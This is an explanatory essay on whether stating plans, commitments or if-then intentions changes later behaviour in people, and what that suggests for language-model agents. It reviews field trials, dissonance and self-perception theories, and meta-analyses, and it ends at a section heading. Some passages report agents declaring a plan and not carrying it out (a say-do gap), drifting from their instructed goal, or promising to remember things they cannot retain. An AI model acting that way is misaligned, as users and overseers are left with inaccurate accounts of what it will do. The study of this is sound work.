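# Plans, public commitments and self-consistency in people, and what they suggest for AI agents

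## What is being compared, and how the evidence is measured

People sometimes state in advance what they will do, for example by writing down when and where they will get a flu shot. A developer can have a language-model agent do the same by telling it to write out its goal and rules before it starts a task. Such an agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, running in a loop in which it reads text, chooses an action such as a web search, reads the result and continues. Psychologists have studied for decades whether such statements change what people do afterwards. Comparable experiments on agents are recent, and people who build agents sometimes defend the practice by citing the human findings. That defence holds only if the effects in people are real and reasonably large, and if their causes have some counterpart in a language model.

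The flu-shot case comes from *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates* (Milkman, Beshears and colleagues, 2011), a field experiment at a utility company in the American Midwest that offered its employees free shots at work. All 3,272 employees in the study received a letter with the dates, times and places of the clinics. Some letters also included the line "Many people find it helpful to make a plan for getting their shot", followed by blanks for a date and a time. Among employees whose letters had no blanks, 33.1 percent got the shot at work. The date-and-time blanks raised that rate by 4.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 7.8).

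Developers mostly give engineering reasons for having agents write down their plans or reasoning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a "think" tool that gives the model a place to write out a reasoning step in the middle of a task. Anthropic lists following policies and making consistent decisions among the tool's benefits, and a sample prompt has the model list the specific rules that apply to a request before it acts. *Manus Context Engineering* describes an agent, Manus, that keeps a to-do list in a file and rewrites it as it works. A typical task takes about 50 tool calls, and rewriting the list puts the objectives back at the end of the text the model is reading, where they have more influence. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) gives the more general reason that a plan turns an objective into a course of action, and examines whether agents carry out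 the approach they declare.

The psychological argument is that people who have made a plan or given their word are more likely to act on it, so an agent that has written "I will not edit files outside this folder" should keep to the rule better than one that has only read it. The best-known version of the claim about people is the principle of commitment and consistency, one of six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed. As *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), a study of persuasion by language models, summarizes it, a person who has made an initial commitment becomes much easier to persuade to meet later demands. This is a causal claim, so the evidence has to show that the earlier statement itself makes the later act more likely. A finding that people who make plans also tend to follow through would not be enough, because organized people may be more likely to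 do both.

### Terms

A *goal intention* is a resolve to reach an outcome without specifying when, where or how, such as "I intend to exercise more." *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes goal intentions as instructions that people give themselves, which include both the level they are aiming for and their determination to reach it.

An *implementation intention*, or if-then plan, ties a specific situation to a specific response. The instructions in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) give the example of someone who plans to pack their swim gear if they come home from work on Monday. The flu-shot letter asked people to write down a date and a time, which is a little looser but still ties the act to a moment that will arrive on its own.

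A *commitment* is a statement or act that binds a person to later behavior, in their own eyes or in other people's. It is a *public commitment* if other people know of it, as when a man tells his colleagues that he won't smoke again. The employees who filled in the blanks made no public commitment, because they kept the letters and neither their employer nor the researchers saw the plans. Many earlier planning studies did not separate planning from public commitment. Milkman and colleagues point out that where researchers delivered the prompt in person or by phone, social pressure could explain the result as well as planning could.

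*Self-consistency* is the tendency to act or judge in line with one's own earlier statements and acts. A woman who signs a petition for a local park, and who later gives money to the park because she signed, shows it. (AI researchers use the same word for an unrelated technique, taking a majority vote over several sampled answers.)

The *question-behavior effect* is a change in behavior caused by asking someone about that behavior. Suppose a canvasser asks some residents whether they expect to vote. If they then vote more often than residents who were not asked, the question caused the difference, even though nobody planned or promised anything. Psychologists also call this the mere-measurement effect or the self-prophecy effect.

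A single prompt can involve several of these at once. A canvasser who asks "What time will you go to vote?" is asking a question, drawing out a plan and getting something close to a promise, and we couldn't tell from a rise in turnout alone which of these caused it. The distinction matters for AI agents because a language model might have a counterpart to one of them but not to another.

### The gap between intention and behavior

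People tend to do what they intend. Sheeran and Webb cite a 2002 synthesis by Sheeran that combined ten meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others), covering 422 studies in all. The average correlation between intention and later behavior was r = 0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is a strong relation by the standards of psychology. Squaring it shows that about 28 percent of the variation in behavior goes along with variation in intention.

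To measure how a change in intentions affects behavior, researchers have to change people's intentions. In *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a control group or to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but behavior by only 0.36.

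A correlation between intention and behavior is likely to overstate the causal effect, because a third factor can produce both. Someone who has run every morning for ten years intends to run and does, but habit would probably get her out of the door whatever she had told a researcher. Someone with free evenings and a gym next door finds it easy both to form the intention to exercise and to act on it. Strengthening the intention of a person who lacks the habit or the gym will therefore do less than the correlation suggests. Participants who report their own behavior may also shade the report to match what they said earlier. Random assignment addresses the third factors, because such habits and circumstances will be about equally common in both groups.

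The size of the overstatement is less clear than the contrast between 0.53 and 0.36 suggests, because the first number is a correlation and the second is a difference in standard deviations. If the whole correlation were causal and the relation linear, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations would raise behavior by 0.53 × 0.66, or 0.35 standard deviations, which is almost exactly what the experiments found. The match may be a coincidence, because the two syntheses cover different studies and a treatment that strengthens intentions may also inform people or teach them a skill, in which case part of the 0.36 did not come from the change in intentions. But the arithmetic suggests that the gap also arises because treatments change intentions by a limited amount and most of the variation in behavior has other causes.

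Sheeran and Webb attribute the mismatch between intention and action mainly to "inclined abstainers", people who meant to do something and did not. Some of them forget. In an experiment by Einstein and colleagues that Sheeran and Webb cite, 8 percent of young, healthy participants failed to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24 percent failed when their attention was divided. Others miss a brief opportunity, have second thoughts when the time comes, or procrastinate. Plan prompts are meant to help inclined abstainers. The blanks in the flu-shot letter gave employees no new argument for vaccination; at most, they helped people get a shot they already wanted.

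### Reading an effect size

The figures 0.66 and 0.36 are values of *d*, the most common measure of effect size in this literature (a close variant goes by the letter *g*). It is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals are spread:

d = (mean of treated group − mean of control group) / standard deviation

Dividing by the spread lets a reader compare a study of exercise minutes with a study of exam marks. It also makes the result, d, hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into a share of people. If scores in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread, the share of treated people who score above the control group's median is Φ(d), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the treatment has no effect, the share is 50 percent.

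| d | Treated people above the control median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.36 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.66 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 79% |

So treatments that put 75 percent of people above the control group's median intention put about 64 percent above its median behavior.

Field trials usually measure how many people did something and give the difference in percentage points. One can roughly convert that difference to d by calculating how far a normal curve would have to shift to produce the same change. For the flu-shot result, d is about 0.1. An effect this small can still be worth having. Here it means one additional vaccination for roughly every 25 letters, and Milkman and colleagues note that the added line of text did not increase the cost of printing or postage.

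An average of published effects can also be too high because positive results are more likely to be published, which is called *publication bias*. Suppose the true effect of a treatment is d = 0.2 and many teams each test it on 30 treated people and 30 controls. A result will be statistically significant only if the observed d exceeds about 0.52, which about one team in nine will find by luck. If journals publish only those studies, every published estimate will be at least two and a half times the true effect, and so will their average in a meta-analysis. Statisticians have methods to detect and correct for this, but the corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing.

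*Preregistration* addresses the problem earlier. Researchers file their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis in a public, dated record before they see the data, so they cannot later present whichever of many comparisons happened to work as the one they had planned. The record also distinguishes findings they predicted from those they discovered afterward. Milkman and colleagues, for instance, say they had not anticipated a larger effect at sites where the clinic opened for a single day. A reader should give such a finding less weight than a predicted one, at least until someone tests it again.

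In a *multi-laboratory replication*, many teams run the same experiment from a shared protocol and pool their data, regardless of what each team finds. The combined sample is far larger than the original, and no single team's luck or technique can dominate the result. A failed replication shows that the effect is less dependable than the first paper implied, but it does not prove that the first result was false, because people and circumstances change.

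### What a statement is to a language model

A language model takes some text and computes the probability of each possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces all its writing this way, including plans and promises.

The context and the weights determine the probabilities. The *context* is all the text the model can read at that step. The *weights* are billions of numbers that training has set and that ordinary use leaves unchanged. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) studies agents that work in steps, each consisting of a written thought, an action and an observation, which is the result that comes back. The context at any step holds the system instructions, the question, all the earlier thoughts, actions and observations, and whatever the agent has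 written so far in the current step. When an agent writes "my goal is to fix the bug without touching the tests", it adds a line to that context, but its weights stay the same. The line can affect later steps because the model reads it again each time, much as it would if a user had typed it.

The statement therefore has no direct influence once it leaves the context. Contexts have a maximum length, and developers shorten long ones to save money or to keep the model focused. Manus, for example, drops the content of web pages and keeps only their addresses. If a plan is dropped too, it affects the next token only through whatever traces remain, such as half-finished work or a summary. A new session starts from the same weights, as though the agent had never made the statement, unless the software saved it and loads it again. A person who forgets a promise may still have friends who remember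 it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents whose replies rely on abilities they may not have, and cites the view from the philosophy of language that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot perform the act. An agent with no memory between sessions makes such a promise when it says "I'll keep that in mind next time".

Text in the context does not always influence what a model does either. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) borrows the idea of prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, from cognitive psychology. Mittal gave models writing tasks with a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters or ending on an exact phrase, and then added other work to the same prompt. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, followed the rule 89 percent of the time without the extra work and 70 percent of the time with five arithmetic problems added, even though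 the rule was still in the prompt. It followed the rule 98 percent of the time when the prompt set the rule apart and ended with a reminder. That version also dropped the original writing task, however, so the reminder may not account for all of the improvement.

Two measures recur in research on agents. The *say-do gap* is the share of cases in which an agent states that it will comply and then does not. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to move away from its original instructed goal over time. Neither measure shows whether stating the goal changed the agent's behavior. Testing that requires comparing runs with the statement to runs without it. This is easier with agents than with people, because a researcher can return an agent to exactly the same point in a task and run it repeatedly under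 each condition.

The choice of comparison can decide the result. Mehta and Datta interrupted agents built on Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, at the third step of a question-answering task and added an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy. Over ten runs per question, the number of steps varied 28 percent less than it did after a neutral filler text of the same length. Compared with the standard agent, the reduction was only about 15 percent and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The reduction was larger against the filler because runs with the filler varied more than runs with nothing added. Accuracy did not improve in either comparison. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that the filler controls only for length, since the commitment prompt also differed in its wording and commanding tone. Any text in the context can change what a model does next,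 whoever wrote it. To credit an agent's commitment, an experimenter would have to show that a plan in the agent's own words does more than the same words supplied by somebody else.

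## Theories of why a statement changes what a person does later

Suppose a woman says on Monday that she will go to the gym on Thursday, and on Thursday she goes. She might have gone anyway, but psychologists and economists have several explanations of how saying so could have made the difference. Some assume that she feels bad about contradicting herself or cares what an audience thinks, while others assume little more than a memory that responds to cues. An explanation doesn't apply to an agent that lacks the feature it assumes, though the agent's statements may still affect its behavior in other ways. The explanations also differ on when a statement should fail to change behavior, so experiments can test them against each other.

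### A link between a cue and a response

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who distinguished implementation intentions from goal intentions in 1993, points out that there are usually many ways to reach a goal. That helps when one of them fails, but a person who has only a goal must still work out when, where and how to start, often in the middle of doing something else. Gollwitzer (1999) explains in *Implementation Intentions* that someone who decides on the spot has to compare the present occasion with others that may come along and settle which of her goals to use it for. A brief opportunity can pass while she does so.

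An if-then plan moves that decision to an earlier time. Suppose the woman plans "If I leave the office on Thursday, then I will drive to the gym." On Gollwitzer's account, specifying the situation makes her mental representation of it more active, so she recalls it better and notices it more easily, even when she is busy. Pairing the situation with a response also creates an association between the two. When she leaves the office, the association starts the response quickly, with little effort and without a new decision. In 1993 Gollwitzer described this as "passing the control of one's behavior on to the environment". The result resembles a habit, but it forms through one deliberate act instead of many repetitions.

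The theory therefore predicts that plans help most when people intend to act but forget, hesitate or miss the moment. Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, think that planning can also help people who lack the means to act, because planners are more likely to anticipate obstacles. But a plan can't remove every obstacle, such as a gym having closed. A plan should also add little when the act is easy to start, and Gollwitzer reports that students finished easy holiday projects about equally often with and without a plan.

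A plan should also have no effect on a person whose goal is weak, or who has already reached it or given it up. Gollwitzer argues for this restriction on functional grounds, because a plan that kept operating after its goal had lapsed would interfere with the person's other goals. The association alone does not imply the restriction, since it could in principle send the woman to the gym after she had stopped caring about exercise. The full theory therefore describes an automatic response that still depends on the person's goal.

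If the response is automatic, the plan should work when attention is divided, and it should help people with poor deliberate control at least as much as others. If the response is tied to a cue, the plan should work only when that cue occurs. If the woman works from home on Thursday, she never leaves the office, so the cue never occurs. A plan may also make people less responsive to occasions it does not name. Gollwitzer and Oettingen's *Planning Promotes Goal Striving* mentions an experiment in which plans about two target words weakened responses to other words that also qualified.

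Gollwitzer and Oettingen argue that if-then plans do not work by making people more committed to the goal or more confident of reaching it, citing a meta-analysis of 66 studies in which forming a plan had negligible effects on both. The planner must already be committed to the goal, and Gollwitzer adds that plans work less well for people who are only weakly committed to the plan itself. Evidence that if-then plans change behavior is therefore not evidence for Cialdini's principle of commitment and consistency, even though both involve stating in advance what one will do.

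### Cognitive dissonance

The best-known theory of consistency is Leon Festinger's, from 1957. Festinger used "cognition" for anything a person knows or believes about the world, herself or her own behavior. Two cognitions are dissonant if, taken by themselves, the opposite of one follows from the other. Dissonance is uncomfortable, and the discomfort motivates the person to reduce it, as hunger motivates her to eat. Festinger described its amount as a weighted proportion, which for a given act one can write as

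dissonance = (total importance of the cognitions that conflict with the act) / (total importance of all cognitions relevant to the act)

On Thursday evening the woman is on her sofa, and "I am staying home" conflicts with "I said I would go." She can remove the conflict by going. She can also decide that exercise is overrated, or remind herself that she slept badly and the roads are icy, which adds thoughts that fit with staying home. Any of these will make her more comfortable. Dissonance theory therefore predicts that she will keep to her statement only if going is easier than the alternatives, and it's often hard to say beforehand which will be easiest.

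The theory makes a more specific prediction about statements that people do not believe. Suppose a man tells someone that a dull task was interesting. He cannot unsay it, so the easiest way to reduce the dissonance is to decide that the task was less dull than he thought. Payment should weaken this effect, because money gives him a good reason for having said it. As an invented example, suppose his belief that the task was dull has an importance of 4 and his wish to be helpful has an importance of 2. If a small payment has an importance of 1, the dissonance is 4/(4 + 2 + 1), or 0.57. If a large payment has an importance of 10, it is 4/(4 + 2 + 10), or 0.25. He should therefore change his mind more after the small payment, which is the opposite of what a simple theory of rewards would predict.

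The same reasoning explains why free choice matters. A man whose boss ordered him to praise the task can explain his words by the order, so he has no need to revise his opinion. Later researchers made choice a condition of the effect. In their "New Look" version of the theory, Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio argued that dissonance comes from being responsible for a foreseeable, unwanted result, whether or not any beliefs conflict. If any of these accounts is right, an oath that an employer makes all its staff recite should have little effect.

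Elliot Aronson, a student of Festinger's, traced the discomfort to the self-concept. An overview titled *Cognitive dissonance* describes his 1968 model, in which dissonance results from acts that do not fit a person's idea of herself as decent and sensible. Thibodeau and Aronson (1992) defended this view against the New Look in *Taking a Closer Look*. On this view, the woman on the sofa is uncomfortable because she thinks of herself as reliable, and reliable people do what they say. Someone who already thought of herself as unreliable should feel less pressure to go. The overview also describes Claude Steele's 1988 self-affirmation theory, in which the threat is to a person's sense of her overall worth. If Steele is right, the woman could stay on the sofa and relieve the discomfort by thinking about something unrelated that she is proud of.

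### Self-perception

Daryl Bem, who set out his theory most fully in 1972, thought psychologists could explain many of the same findings without assuming that people feel discomfort. In his account, people often have no clear inner view of their own attitudes, so they infer them as an outside observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. If nobody pressed the woman in the earlier example to sign the petition for a park, she may have concluded that she cares about parks and later given money because of that attitude. Isenberg and Brauer, in *Commitment and Consistency*, call this the most popular explanation of the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one.

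In self-perception theory, an act changes a person's view of her own attitude only if she remembers the act and has no better guide to that attitude. Someone who has campaigned for parks for twenty years learns nothing about herself from one signature. The act must also lack an obvious outside cause. If she was paid fifty dollars to sign, her signature is weak evidence that she loves parks. Self-perception and dissonance theories therefore both predict a larger effect when payment is small and choice is free, so experiments that vary only payment or choice cannot distinguish between them.

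Other experiments can tell the two theories apart. If discomfort drives the change, then people who blame their unease on something else, such as a pill they have just taken, should change less. If people instead infer their attitudes from what they did, the pill should make no difference. The theories also cover different acts. Signing a petition for a park you already mildly like involves no contradiction, so dissonance gives no reason to expect a change, but self-perception predicts that signing could strengthen that liking. Self-perception also predicts that the effect should carry over when a different person asks on behalf of a different cause, because the signer has learned something about herself.

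### Self-presentation

A person may also keep to a statement because other people heard it. This is self-presentation, which Isenberg and Brauer define as conveying oneself to others to create a specific image in their minds. If the woman has told her colleagues about the gym, they may ask about it on Friday, and she would rather not look like someone who only talks about exercise. This motive affects her only if she cares what they think and believes they may find out whether she went.

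Isenberg and Brauer report that public statements work better than private ones and attribute the difference to greater accountability. But dissonance could produce the same difference. Isenberg and Brauer also note that commitments bind more strongly the harder they are to revoke, and a statement is hard to revoke when colleagues remember it.

An experimenter can learn more by separately varying whether others hear the statement and whether they will see the later act. If the colleagues hear the statement but cannot check whether the woman went to the gym, and she is only protecting her image, the statement should not get her to go. If dissonance or self-perception is at work, it could still change what she does when nobody is watching. Concern for her image may also affect what she tells her colleagues on Friday, which is a reason to distrust studies of public pledges that rely on people's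 own reports.

### Keeping a promise

A promise involves another person who may rely on it. People sometimes keep promises to strangers even when they would gain by breaking them and nobody would know who had done it. Concern for one's image does not easily explain this. Economists have proposed two motives. The first, guilt aversion, is a dislike of giving other people less than they expect. On this account, a promise works by raising the other person's expectations. The second is a dislike of breaking one's word, whatever anybody expects.

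A small example shows how the two come apart. Ana has $10 and has promised $4 of it to a stranger. She thinks the stranger puts the chance that she will pay at *p*, and so expects 4*p* dollars on average. If she pays, she has $6. If she does not, guilt aversion makes the outcome worth

10 − *g* × 4*p*

to her, where *g* measures how much each dollar of the stranger's disappointment bothers her. She pays if *g* × *p* is greater than 1. With *g* = 1.5, she pays a stranger who is certain of the money, but she keeps the $10 if the stranger sees it as a coin toss. If what bothers her is breaking her word, she instead suffers a fixed cost *c* when she fails to pay. Then she pays if *c* is greater than 4, and *p* does not matter.

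Guilt aversion predicts that anything that raises the stranger's expectations will have the same effect as Ana's promise, even a promise made by somebody else. It also predicts that a promise from Ana will have no effect if it never reached the stranger. The word-keeping account predicts that Ana's own promise will affect her even if the stranger never received it, and that somebody else's promise will not. An experimenter can test these predictions by letting people exchange promises and then secretly giving some of them new partners. Ana would then face a stranger who expects money because of another person's promise. She would have a reason to pay under guilt aversion but not under the word-keeping account.

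Neither motive applies straightforwardly to a plan that a person writes down and shows to no one. She could see it as a promise to herself, but she could release herself from it at any time.

### Accessibility and fluency

The question-behavior effect is harder to explain in these terms, since a person who answers "Do you expect to recycle?" has usually promised nothing and may not have planned anything. *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) sorts the many proposed explanations into four families, based on attitudes, consistency, fluency and motivation. The consistency explanations mostly rely on dissonance again, proposing that the question reminds people that they ought to recycle and often haven't, and that they change their behavior to relieve the discomfort. The list also includes Cialdini's simpler idea that people act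 in line with the answer they gave, though Spangenberg and colleagues cite a 2003 test that did not support it.

In the attitude account, asking people whether they will do something brings to mind how they feel about it. Their attitude is then more *accessible*, meaning that it comes to mind more readily, so it has more influence when they can act on it. On this account, a question can also reduce a behavior. Asking people whether they will buy a certain candy bar should make those who like it more likely to choose it and those who dislike it less likely. The question should have little effect for a brand-new product, because nobody has an attitude toward it yet.

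*Fluency* is the ease with which the mind handles something. To answer a question about buying a particular ice cream, a person briefly runs through the choice in her head. Later, at the freezer, the same response comes easily, and she takes the ease as a sign that she is inclined to buy it. The effect should be larger for an unfamiliar product, since she has few competing thoughts about it. It should be smaller if the question is about ice cream in general, because that makes every brand equally easy to choose. In a related idea, the question calls up a mental image of the act, and the image then guides behavior.

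In the motivational accounts, the question activates an intention or prompts a rough plan. Spangenberg and colleagues infer that an active intention should last until the person has carried it out, while an attitude, a fluent response or a feeling of dissonance should fade with time after the question. The accounts also make different predictions about questions that mention a period such as "next week". Motivational accounts predict a larger effect, because the period makes a plan easier to form. Dissonance accounts predict a smaller one, because a question about one week at the gym is easier to dismiss than a question about going at all.

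These explanations are easier to tell apart in theory than in the evidence. Spangenberg and colleagues knew of only three studies that had tested them directly against each other. Most of the support for each explanation comes from showing when the effect appears or disappears, and there is little direct evidence of the process itself. Spangenberg and colleagues also think a single mechanism may not account for the effect.

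### Moral licensing

Most of these theories predict that people will act more in line with what they said, but the theory of moral licensing predicts that they can act less in line with it. A person who has done something good, or has merely said that she will, feels better about herself and then allows herself a lapse. For example, a woman who announces that she is going to get fit might then order dessert and skip a workout.

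Psychologists distinguish two versions. In the first, good deeds build up moral *credits*, like a bank balance. The woman knows that skipping the gym is a lapse, but she feels she has earned it. In the second, good deeds serve as *credentials* that change how she interprets the lapse. She sees herself as someone who takes her health seriously, so she regards a missed session as sensible rest. Credits could excuse any kind of lapse, even an obvious one, while credentials should help mainly with lapses that can be interpreted as innocent. Both versions require a person who cares about being good and whose opinion of herself has risen enough to allow for a lapse.

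Moral licensing, self-perception and Aronson's version of dissonance all assume that a statement affects how the speaker sees herself, but they differ on what she does next. One proposal is that it depends on how she interprets the statement. She should act consistently with a statement about exercise if she takes it as a sign that she cares about fitness, but she may relax if she takes it as progress toward getting fit. Another proposal is that it depends on how much the statement required of her. A statement that required no sacrifice is weak evidence of her character but may still leave her pleased with herself, so such statements should be the most likely to license a lapse.

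Before they collect data, researchers need to specify when they expect a statement to produce consistency and when they expect it to produce licensing. Otherwise they can attribute any rise in the behavior to consistency and any fall to licensing, and no result could count against the two theories together. Also, if a pledge makes some people stricter and others laxer, the mean effect may be close to zero even though the pledge changed what nearly everyone did.

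### The predictions side by side

Someone who freely makes a promise to a friend in front of others may keep it to avoid dissonance, to protect her image and to avoid disappointing the friend. Because one promise can involve all three mechanisms, the last column of the table lists predictions that help distinguish each mechanism from the most similar ones.

| Mechanism | What it needs in the person | Distinctive prediction |
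|---|---|---|
| Cue-response link | A current goal, and a memory that ties a situation to a response | Helps people who forget or miss the moment, and only when the named cue appears |
| Cognitive dissonance | Discomfort at a conflict, and a sense of having chosen freely | Weakens if the person blames the discomfort on something else |
| Dissonance, self-concept version | A view of oneself as decent and sensible | Weaker in people who expect little of themselves |
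| Self-perception | An unclear attitude, and memory of an act with no obvious outside cause | Works without discomfort, even for acts that fit existing attitudes |
| Self-presentation | Concern for what an audience thinks | Disappears if the audience cannot learn of the later act |
| Promise-keeping: expectations | Guilt at disappointing someone | Follows what the other person expects, whoever raised the expectation |
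| Promise-keeping: one's word | Dislike of breaking one's own promise | Stays the same whatever the other person expects |
| Attitude accessibility | An existing attitude toward the act | Reduces the behavior in people who dislike it |
| Fluency | Having mentally run through the response | Stronger for unfamiliar acts and specific questions |
| Moral licensing | A wish to be good, and a self-image with room to spare | The statement makes a lapse more likely |

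## Laboratory experiments and meta-analyses on if-then plans

If an if-then plan works by linking a cue to a response, people who make one should reach their goals more often than people who don't, and they should act promptly when the cue appears. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997), in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, tested both predictions with students in Munich. They first asked 111 women which projects they meant to finish over the Christmas break, and whether they had already decided when and where to start. Among difficult projects, such as writing a term paper, the students finished 62 percent of those with a plan and 22 percent of those without one. But they had also planned more often for projects that they considered important and had already put work into. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for importance and two other features of the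 projects. Differences they hadn't measured could still explain the result, so in their next study they chose at random who would make a plan.

### The Christmas report

One week before Christmas, an experimenter approached 86 students around the University of Munich and asked them to help with a study of leisure time. They agreed to write up to two pages about how they had spent Christmas Eve, and to do it during the two public holidays that followed. Half of them also chose a time and place to start, such as right after breakfast in a quiet corner of the living room. They pictured the moment, silently told themselves that they would write the report then, and handed back a sheet with their choice written on it. All the students received a form and a stamped envelope and identified themselves only by a code.

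The researchers received 39 reports and could assign 36 of them to a group; the other three had no code. Twelve of the 17 planners (71 percent) had written their reports within the two days, compared with 6 of the 19 students in the control group (32 percent). On average, planners wrote 2.3 days after Christmas Eve and the control group 7.7 days after. The students supplied these dates themselves, but the postmarks showed a similar difference. Ten of the 12 planners who wrote on time did so on the day they had named.

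The 71 and 32 percent figures cover only the students who sent in a usable report. If each group had 43 members, the researchers had an on-time report from 28 percent of all planners and 14 percent of all controls. With groups of this size, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine even if planning had no effect. The effect size d is about 1.0 among those who replied and about 0.5 among all students.

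Planners were no more likely than the others to send a report, and their reports were shorter (183 words against 258). So the plan seems to have led students to write sooner without making them more eager to help, as Gollwitzer's theory predicts. But besides making a plan, the planners told themselves they would write the report and gave the experimenter a written record of when. The codes removed most of the social pressure, but a student who dislikes breaking her word might still have felt bound by that record.

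### Timing the response

Because the students wrote at home, nobody could see how quickly they acted once their chosen moment came. In a third study, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter had 60 male students watch a video of a man making eight hostile statements about foreigners. During a second viewing, the students pressed a button at the point in each statement where it would be best to object. One group also said "I will speak up here!" at each of these points. After a five-minute distraction and a memory test, everyone watched the statements again, mixed with new ones, and could stop the tape to object.

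The planners stopped it an average of 4.8 seconds from their marks, and the other students 6.0 seconds. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.05), but the design rules out some other explanations. The students did not know that the computer had recorded their marks, so the planners had no reason to stop near them to look consistent. One of the two control groups knew from the start that it would have to answer the statements, though it expected to answer in writing. It came no closer to its marks than the other control group, so having time to prepare arguments doesn't explain the result either.

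Speaking up at the chosen moment did not make the objections more convincing on average. Planners who were very interested in the topic argued better than comparable controls, while those with little interest argued worse. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter suggest that a plan helps only if the person has something useful to do when the cue arrives. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from splitting 60 people into four small groups after the whole sample had shown no difference.

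*If-then planning* (2020), a review that Gollwitzer co-wrote, describes a more exact test, in which students classified geometric figures by pressing keys. The instructions emphasized one figure, for example a plain square. Some students aimed to classify it as fast as possible, while others planned "If I see the square, then I'll press the key as quickly as possible." Both groups wanted to be fast, but only the planners had linked the key to the figure. The planners responded faster to the square, without making more mistakes, and to similar figures that needed the same key. When a similar figure needed a different key, they made more errors. Extra effort would not easily explain those errors, but they would be expected if seeing a figure like the square started the planned response and the student then had to stop it.

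The other half of the theory is that planning makes the cue itself come to mind more readily. Researchers have tested this with lexical decisions, in which a person sees a string of letters and decides as quickly as possible whether it is a word. *Planning and the Implementation of Goals* reports that planners were faster when the word named part of their planned situation, and that this speed statistically accounted for their greater success in reaching the goal. The second result is weaker evidence because the researchers randomly assigned the plans, but not how readily the cue came to mind. Something else may have made some people both faster at recognizing the words and better at reaching the goal.

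### The average effect and its correction

Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 independent tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found an average effect of d = 0.65. The tests had more than 8,000 participants, according to Gollwitzer and Oettingen. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005) cite a similar average of 0.70, which Sheeran had calculated from the first 15 studies.

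Later evidence has brought the average down. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025; first published online in 2024) is a meta-analysis of 642 tests. The average effects on different kinds of outcome (thoughts, feelings and behavior) ranged from d = 0.27 to d = 0.66. *Implementation Intentions*, a glossary entry from The Behavioral Scientist, gives an overall average of 0.36 (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.40) from the same meta-analysis and identifies 0.27 as the figure for behavior. These two numbers are second-hand, although 0.27 matches the bottom of the range in the meta-analysis's abstract. If the entry is right, plans had their smallest average effect on behavior.

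The same entry gives two corrections for publication bias, which lead to very different conclusions. *Trim-and-fill* assumes that small studies should scatter evenly around the average. If small studies with low results seem to be missing, it adds imaginary ones to restore the balance. This lowered the average only from 0.36 to 0.35. But trim-and-fill often corrects too little when journals select studies for statistical significance.

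The other method, *robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, gave 0.15, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.22. It fits many models, some of which assume that the treatment has an effect and some that it has none. The models also make different assumptions about whether and how publication favored statistically significant results. The method then averages the models' estimates, giving more weight to models that predicted the data better. In a simplified example, if the models with an effect estimate it at 0.20 and together receive 75 percent of the weight, the combined estimate is 0.75 × 0.20, or 0.15, because the other models contribute zero.

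Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this averaging can pull a real effect toward zero twice, first through the analyst's starting assumptions about effect size and again through the weight on the models without an effect. The second pull can hardly matter here, because the interval would have included zero if those models had kept more than a few percent of the weight, and its lower end is 0.08. The first pull should also be small, because 642 tests provide enough data to usually outweigh the starting assumptions. A more serious uncertainty is whether any of the models correctly describes how studies went missing. I would therefore treat 0.15 as a reasonable low estimate, with the true average probably between 0.15 and 0.36.

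The table converts these figures with the formula given earlier, Φ(d).

| Evidence | d | Planners above the control median |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 studies (2002) | 0.70 | 76% |
| 94 tests (2006) | 0.65 | 74% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 64% |
| 642-test analysis, behavior only | 0.27 | 61% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes, robust Bayesian correction | 0.15 | 56% |

The expected benefit, measured from the 50 percent that no effect would give, falls from 24 people in 100 under the 2006 average to 6 under the corrected one. The corrected average covers thoughts and feelings as well as behavior. If publication bias inflated the behavioral results in the same proportion, the corrected effect on behavior would be about 0.27 × 0.15/0.36, or 0.11. That is close to the effect of the flu-shot letter, but the proportion is a guess because bias may well differ between kinds of study.

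Most of these syntheses come from the people who developed the theory. Gollwitzer and his longtime collaborator Sheeran co-wrote both the 2006 and 2025 meta-analyses. *Changing Behavior Using the Model of Action Phases*, a chapter they wrote with Lucas Keller, pools six earlier meta-analyses, whose average effects range from 0.24 to 0.99, into an overall effect of 0.54. The three call this effect at least "substantively important" because an American clearinghouse for education research applies that label to effects of 0.25 or more, a threshold that the corrected estimate of 0.15 would not meet.

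Reviewers who believe in a theory can do careful work, and Sheeran and colleagues have put their dataset in a public repository, so critics can reanalyze it. But reviewers decide which studies to include and which outcome to take from each, and those decisions can change the average effect. A preregistered replication in many laboratories would avoid both problems.

### When plans work better

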